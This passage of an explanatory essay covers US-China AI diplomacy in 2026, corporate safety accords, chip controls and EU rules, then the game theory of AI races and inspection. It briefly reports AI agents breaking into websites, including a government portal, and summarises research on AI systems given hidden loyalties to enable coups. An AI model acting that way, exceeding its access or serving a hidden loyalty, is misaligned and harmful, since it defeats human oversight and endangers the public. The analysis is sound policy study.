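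Trump's public position was hard to reconcile with the talks. By 24 September, the first dialogue had already taken place, yet he was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That day, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*).

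The Washington summit nevertheless produced a two-part agreement. The White House fact sheet described a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

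The missing definition matters because governments will disagree about what counts as an incident. AI agents built by OpenAI have broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. If such agents entered a Chinese network, the Chinese government might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick message from the US government could prevent retaliation. But sending it would mean admitting that an American company had lost control of its product. Without a rule about when to call, a government may choose to stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

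Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, described wider aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would not slow either country down, and it would be useful even between rivals because each government could make its own companies' systems safer without giving up any of those systems.

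### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet on the Washington summit appeared, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the American companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies have since accepted deadlines, which were set out in a White House statement and listed in Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls to keep models from unexpectedly gaining access to digital or technical systems. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards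 for these controls, and an independent committee of its board is to have met to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

Biden had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies in July 2023, including a promise to have outsiders test their models. Trump's accord goes further by setting deadlines, which let outsiders see whether the companies have done what they promised. But each company hires its own auditor, who may be lenient to avoid losing a client. The government has also not named a penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring a bad audit.

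Defenders of the accord could argue that Congress has passed no comparable law, that legislation takes years, and that technical standards are easier to correct while they are voluntary. These are reasonable arguments for starting with an accord but weaker ones for stopping there, because the companies most likely to cause harm may also be the quickest to abandon a promise that costs them money.

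### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem.

Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, in a CNBC interview. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements and insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. In the same interview, he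 argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. In the broader version from Xi's side, reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI always remains under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Volný, observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. In 2024, by contrast, both governments had published the sentence on nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more weapons than the old one, but only the American side has described it that way.

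The leaders could agree on a text that day when they wanted one. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration after a three-way meeting. Its four points, given in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but not AI. This omission alone doesn't prove much, since Russia was a party to the declaration and the understanding on AI was between Washington and Beijing. The Chinese account of the two-way meeting also leaves out Bessent's version, and that is harder to explain.

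Even if both presidents accept Bessent's wording, its meaning is unclear. Volný asked whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. An officer could approve a plan in the morning and leave software to choose hundreds of targets by evening, and the government could still claim that a human was involved. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always require a person to approve each strike. Whether the Shenzhen understanding requires any real change from the American military therefore depends on what "involved" means. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

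Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks vague wording could fail in war. He told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI in order to make decisions faster than its enemies. Under the pressure of war, commanders may come to rely on AI recommendations unless their governments have defined which decisions humans must make. Liao thinks deadly mistakes will recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. He added that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which makes it harder to write precise limits.

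Over those two days, Trump spoke both against regulating AI and in favour of limits on it. Before meeting Xi, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Back in Washington the next day, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China. In the same briefing, he urged American communities to accept more data centres and announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad.

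These statements are compatible if "globalist" means rules made by an international body and "joint guardrails" means rules that the two strongest countries make for themselves. Many American conservatives would see the difference, because they object to foreign officials having authority over the United States, not to deals with other countries. But Trump has not reconciled the promise of guardrails with his wish for faster construction, since effective guardrails would at some point stop a company from building or releasing something.

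Other heads of government wanted more global governance of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same summit that the lack of it posed an "enormous risk" and that "it is past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The public's general distrust of "leaders" can hide such differences between them. However, Canada would give up much less than the United States or China under a limit on frontier AI.

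### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls mainly restricted chip shipments to China, while the new rules target Chinese companies that rent the same chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

American policy on chip exports has changed direction more than once. Biden tightened controls several times from 2022 onwards. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. After Shenzhen, Bessent confirmed that the H200, which he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and said China had ordered few of them. Trump told reporters he wanted to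 sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

Export controls are the most forceful action any American leader has taken on AI, and they restrain rival countries. They show that officials take the technology seriously as a source of power. Supporters often say the controls could also improve safety, because a country with a secure lead could use some of it for testing, whereas one only weeks ahead could not. So far, Trump has not offered to use the lead this way.

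American trade controls make agreement harder in the meantime. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. A Chinese official could fairly ask why a government that has just tightened its controls should expect trust. The American answer is that trade and the military risks of AI are separate matters, and that a country can object to a rival's trade policy and still agree with it that software should not start a war.

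### Rival groupings

Both governments are also recruiting partners. The American coalition, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

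In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would share AI with poorer countries, coordinate rules, and offer an alternative to control of the technology by a few countries or companies. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

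Neither project limits what its leading member may build. Pax Silica is meant to keep technology away from rivals, while the Chinese organisation is meant to spread it among friendly countries. For now, they mostly give each government more allies in the competition. Both could later help with restraint. Pax Silica includes several countries that the chip industry depends on, so its members could help enforce a limit on compute. The Chinese organisation has many poorer members, and their involvement could make a deal between two great powers look less like a cartel.

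China has shown no more willingness to slow down than the United States. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of getting AI devices and agents to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping called for more "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to Daily Sabah. He uses "human control" to mean supervising AI as it spreads, and he has not suggested building less of it.

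A sceptic in Washington therefore has real evidence that China would not follow an American slowdown. That evidence is incomplete, because no American president has offered Beijing a slowdown that would bind both countries. Xi's refusal to slow down unilaterally is consistent with wanting to win, but also with being willing to stop if the United States did.

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU has gone further than either of them by passing a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, the act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that only very large models reach. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Breaching these duties can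 lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The comparison shows that elected leaders can turn concern about AI into obligations backed by fines. It is less informative about restraint between rivals, because the Act binds companies and exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover the decisions that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen. European companies also build few of the most capable models, which made the law easier for European leaders to pass than it would be for American ones. Vance objected in Paris that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and supporters of the law have to answer him with evidence of what the rules achieve.

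China has binding rules too. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" in the chatbots' output. The rule limits companies, and it also helps the Communist Party hold on to power. The number of AI rules a country has is therefore a poor measure of whether its leaders govern AI responsibly.

### Leaders who might misuse AI themselves

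Besides doing too little about AI, national leaders might use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this danger comes from leaders as well as from the heads of AI companies and senior military officers. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people's help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep offices running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

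Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a loyalty that would stay hidden as the system spread through the army and the government. Or a few people could have much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, have outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest ones among several institutions.

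The argument depends on AI that is much more capable and more widely used in armies than today's, and it is not an accusation that any particular leader is planning a coup. It reveals a gap in what Trump and Xi discussed. Keeping a human in control of military AI protects people from a machine that errs or disobeys, but not from the human in control, who could use a perfectly obedient army to seize power.

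In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which supplied AI to the Pentagon, disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit every lawful use. When it would not, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally directed at companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, so the military still had an AI supplier.

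The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces of a democracy may do. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old. American agencies can buy large amounts of personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and AI makes it possible to search all of it. The dispute shows that the administration was willing to punish a company for keeping a limit that officials claimed they had no wish to cross, though not that it intended to misuse AI.

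In China, no company could openly refuse the army in this way, and no independent court would hear its case. The government responds to fears of misuse by saying that the state guards public security and keeps AI under human control. People who already trust the Communist Party may accept this, but it gives everyone else no way to check whether it is true.

### A start, or gestures

Some observers see the agreements of 2026 as a beginning like those that led to earlier arms control. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new AI channel might be the most important result of the September meeting, ahead of the tariff truce. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), commenting on the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. On this view, rivals must first learn to talk, agree on words and get used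 to warning each other, and limits come later, if at all. Trump's change of position fits this view. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails.

The opposite reading is that the leaders have made gestures but taken on no obligations. After three years of summits, neither the United States nor China has accepted a written limit on building AI, a way to check the other's conduct or a penalty for breaking a promise. The steps with real force have been export controls against a rival and Washington's punishment of a company that set its own limits. Leaders give up little by speaking warmly about safety, and doing so is useful to a president whose party has just lost the midterm elections and to a host who wants a successful summit.

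The published record better fits the sceptics' description of what exists today. But the dialogue and the channel are only a few months old, so it is still hard to tell whether they are the start of something more or only a gesture.

Announcements are also a poor way to tell the two apart. A government writes its account of a summit for its own public, and may describe a shared position that the other side never fully took. After the May summit, Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American and Chinese accounts of "strategic stability" and found that the two governments meant different things by the term, which she called a "mutually useful ambiguity". The understanding on military AI could be similarly ambiguous. Officials may also by now have agreed on more than they have announced, since they were discussing guardrails in September while the president was rejecting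 them in public.

Sacrifices are better evidence of a leader's sincerity than statements, although they too need interpreting. A government that delays a weapon, lets foreign experts see its tests or reports an embarrassing incident to its rival gives something up, which a leader who only wanted applause would be unlikely to do. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly done any of these things for the sake of an agreement on AI.

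Trump and Xi could next discuss AI at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). American officials had cut back the summit's agenda months earlier and treated the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents, according to unnamed sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). Trade will also demand the presidents' attention there, because the tariff truce runs out on 10 January. A written definition of a "major military action", or a list of the incidents that each side must report, would be the first sign that the two governments intend to hold each other to commitments.

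## Why rivals find restraint hard, in theory

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult if both sides want it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several answers, which call for different remedies.

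### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

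In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find this structure in the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. They think the structure is wrong for AI. They also warn against reading much into the exact numbers in such tables, because only the order of the numbers matters in a single round.

The game changes if racing is dangerous for everyone. Suppose that whenever at least one state races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −15 to both. With the other payoffs as before, the table becomes:

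| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | −2.2, −2.2 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too (3 rather than 1). If B races, A still does best by racing (−2.2 rather than −3), because if A held back it would face the danger anyway and also lose the race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither A nor B gains by changing course on its own.

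In a stag hunt, whether a state should hold back depends largely on how confident it is that its rival will too. With the numbers above, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that B will. If the risk of disaster were 12% instead of 20%, A would need to be about 69% sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence is enough, and a state has the most to gain from racing when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

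If a race is a stag hunt, reassurance could therefore be enough to stop it. Leaders could exchange visits, publish test results or slow down a little first and see whether the other side follows. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same gestures would achieve nothing unless the states also changed the payoffs, for instance with penalties for racing.

Which game describes AI depends on how dangerous leaders think it is and how much they want to win. In the example, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. If winning alone were worth 21 instead of 5, the risk would have to exceed 50%. Two leaders who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to race if one expects AI to bring lasting military dominance and the other a modest economic advantage. They may also be playing different games, in which case a government that would gladly hold back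 alongside its rival still has to race if the rival would rather win alone.

Hassabis and Amodei described a stag hunt. But a company loses nothing by saying it would stop if everyone else did, so their answers are weak evidence of what their companies would do.

Neither table includes bargaining over terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to describe a basic conflict in any negotiation between adversaries. Both sides would benefit from cooperating, but each wants the best possible terms. Two governments that both want a limit can therefore still fail to agree on where to set it. A freeze on frontier AI today, for example, would preserve the American lead in chips, so China would probably ask for something in return.

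### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can end up threatening each other. A state that arms for its own protection usually also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and less safe.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress alarms few neighbours because it can't be used to invade them. AI seems to meet the second condition, because much of it is dual-use and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it serves attack or defence. The first condition is harder to judge, because whether attackers have the advantage depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws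 in their software.

American chip controls fit the pattern. Officials in Washington see them as protection against a dangerous rival, while officials in Beijing see them as an attempt to keep China weak. That gives China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust American proposals to slow AI development.

Some sceptics of treaties think the rivals' aims truly conflict, and that misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their rivalry. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants stability, while China and Russia want to overturn the order that stability would preserve, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. If he is right about the aims, friendly gestures will not end the race, because the fear is justified. But his conclusion is too strong, because a government that wants to change the world order can also want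 to avoid losing control of its own AI. On that narrower point, its interests may overlap with its rival's.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes an obstacle that remains even when rivals understand each other perfectly. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to respect the settlement, because it will later be able to demand more. The other side may attack before that happens.

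Superintelligence would raise this problem in an extreme form. Suppose the United States were close to building it and promised never to use it to coerce China. No court or army could enforce that promise later, and a future president might break it. So China would have a reason to race, or to stop the American project by force, even if its leaders completely trusted the current president.

The same problem weakens the argument that a country should first secure a lead and then give up some of it to work on safety. The rival has no assurance that the leading country would do this, so an effort to gain a safe margin looks the same as an effort to dominate.

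### When the other side discovers cheating late

States deal with each other repeatedly, and a state that cheats today can lose the benefits of restraint tomorrow. Suppose that they play the first game above round after round, and that each follows a simple rule: hold back until you discover that the other has cheated, then race for good. Four quantities decide whether the rule works, besides the time it takes to discover cheating:

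- T is the payoff per round from cheating while the other holds back (5 in the table).
- R is the payoff from mutual restraint (3).
- P is the payoff from mutual racing (1).
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low for an impatient leader, or for one who doubts that the agreement will last.

A state that holds back forever gets R in every round. With each round weighted by δ, this adds up to R/(1−δ). If the other side takes k rounds to discover cheating, a cheater gets T for k rounds and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1−δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1−δᵏ) + Pδᵏ. Rearranged, the condition for lasting restraint is:

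**δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)**

With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side discovers cheating after one round, a state must give the next round at least half the weight of the present one. If discovery takes four rounds, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.84 or more. Raising T, the payoff from cheating, to 21 makes the right-hand side 18/20, or 0.9.

| | Lowest δ if discovery takes 1 round | Lowest δ if discovery takes 4 rounds |
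|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| **T = 21** | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Slow detection and winner-take-all stakes each make restraint harder, and each worsens the effect of the other. A state with a discount factor of δ=0.95 would keep to the agreement even if discovery took 13 rounds when the per-round payoff from cheating is T=5, but with T=21 it would cheat if discovery took more than two.

Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. If mutual racing were worth −15 instead of 1, the threshold for T=21 and one round would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, because a cheater would have much more to lose when the race resumed. If the other side could discover cheating at once (k=0), the left-hand side would be 1 and the condition would hold however large the prize.

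The formula overstates how easily restraint can last when a cheater could win permanently. It assumes that the victim can always respond by racing, which reduces the cheater's payoff to P. But a state that achieved a breakout, a fast move from compliance to a decisive advantage, would keep T forever, and no amount of patience would deter it. The agreement then depends mainly on whether inspectors can discover a secret project before it succeeds. If a breakout takes three months and discovery takes six, the agreement will not hold.

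It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. Under the rule above, a single mistaken accusation would start a permanent race. States can adopt a more forgiving rule, such as racing for a few rounds and then trying restraint again, but this weakens the punishment that deters cheating.

### Delay and trust in newer models

Two models from 2026 cover the same issues for AI companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any time. A "safety threshold", which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

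The outcome depends on how large this risk is compared with the profit from getting ahead. When the risk is low, the firms cannot keep up a joint slow pace. When it is high, they can, and a race with both always at full speed is no longer stable. In between, both the joint slow pace and the race are stable, as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example from the middle range, a leading firm that briefly slows down against a rival that never does loses only about 1.5% of its expected payoff, though a firm that cared only about its own profit would still refuse to try restraint first.

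Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models until it deploys them. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain a slow pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough, much as in the formula above. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and its rival notices too late to prevent this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. At high enough risk, the firms can sustain the slow pace however long the delay, because racing is unattractive even to a firm that could do it undetected.

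In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low and firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. At high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can destabilize early stopping at intermediate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Early stopping becomes stable again only if detection gets faster still.

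The worst combination in that model is no trust and no way to verify, which is how David Sacks sees the situation with China. But Fudenberg and Koh let detection speed vary, and governments could try to improve it. Both models describe firms that maximise profit, so they should be applied to states with care. A government that falls behind may fear for its country's survival, so it can have more at stake than a firm that loses customers.

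### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

The earlier paper *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would sacrifice if they could not make any agreement. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

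A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on another team's success depends on the "enmity" between them. At the maximum enmity of 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

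| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Teams that don't know their own or their rival's strength have little reason to gamble, since each may well be ahead already. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When both teams know each other's strength as well as their own, the danger is greatest in close races. A leader with an advantage of only 0.1 can't raise its safety level above 0.1 without giving its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 90%.

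Full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, if they know no one's capability, including their own.

More competitors usually make things worse. In the example with maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% for ignorant teams, and from 42% to 67% for teams that know everything. This matters for an agreement between only the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were presumably nowhere near the frontier, so the count overstates the number of serious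 competitors.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research involves luck and the less advanced state sometimes gets there first. They add a measure of "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, while at 0 it gives no advantage.

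In their example with high enmity, when decisiveness is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if both states know everything about each other than if each knows only about itself. Below that, openness makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain less by cutting corners. The warning against sharing information therefore applies mainly to races in which a tiny lead decides the winner. Some people expect a race to superintelligence to work this way, because an AI that improves itself could turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one, though nobody knows whether that would happen.

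Historical cases fit the model reasonably well. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were close behind and hurried to launch their own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. American overestimates of Soviet missiles, encouraged by Soviet boasting, led to a rapid American build-up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so the cases don't test the theory.

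In both models, a large and well-known lead lets the leader be careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind will usually hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wide gap between bitter enemies raises the risk. The best American and Chinese AI models are nearly level, so neither country currently has a comfortable lead.

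### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspectors tend to learn both whether a rival is keeping a promise and how advanced it is. Knowing the first makes restraint easier, but knowing the second can encourage a state to cut corners.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply Fearon's puzzle to weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle agree on the balance of power their arms race would produce, and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect anything.

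Coe and Vaynman argue that restraint is hard because inspection also helps an attacker. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may learn where its defences are weak. An agreement therefore needs inspection that reveals enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If every inspection that would catch cheating exposes too much, no agreement is possible. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

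Inspections raise another form of Fearon's commitment problem. The inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns, so the inspected state keeps inspectors out. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is an example. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. His obstruction made it look as though he still had something to hide, and contributed to the invasion of 2003.

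More encouragingly, Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, even about a weapon that would change the balance of power quickly and decisively. The victim of cheating would find out immediately and be no worse off than without an agreement. Inspection of this kind corresponds to k=0 in the formula above.

Their evidence is broad, since the arms races they examine, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for about 40% of global military effort in the past two centuries. But it is harder to show that security was the real reason whenever a government refused inspection. A government that simply wants to keep its weapons can claim to be worried about spies, and Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their own military had resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence.

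AI probably makes the conflict between the two requirements worse. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to check than limits on warships, because warships are large and cyber weapons closely resemble civilian tools. An inspector looking for a forbidden AI system might also see how a permitted one works, and stolen software is much easier to copy than a stolen warship. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector or better remote sensors could help. But neutrality is hard to guarantee, since the United States reportedly used United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

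### Race, deter or hold back

People who accept much of this theory draw opposite conclusions from it, and some think their country should win the race. Fudenberg and Koh list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have warned that a rival would press ahead if one side slowed down. They are right that holding back alone is a mistake in a prisoner's dilemma where neither side can check on the other. The race models also give them some support, because the side with a wide lead has room to be careful.

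To get such a margin, however, a country would have to race from near-equality, where the models predict the most danger, against a rival that reacts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that advocates of racing may overestimate what victory would bring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A defender of racing can reply that China would race anyway, in which case American restraint would not prevent the danger. That reply deserves an answer based on evidence about China rather than theory.

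Others want to deter the race with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will disable a rival's AI project before it gains a vast advantage, because the rival might use the AI against them or lose control of it. The threat of sabotage should then discourage everyone from seeking such an advantage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

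In the formula, MAIM reduces the gain from cheating. If sabotage had an even chance of cutting that gain from 21 to 1, the expected gain would be 11, and the lowest δ when cheating is discovered after one round would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. MAIM also requires no trust, and it may describe how states would behave even if no one adopted it as a policy.

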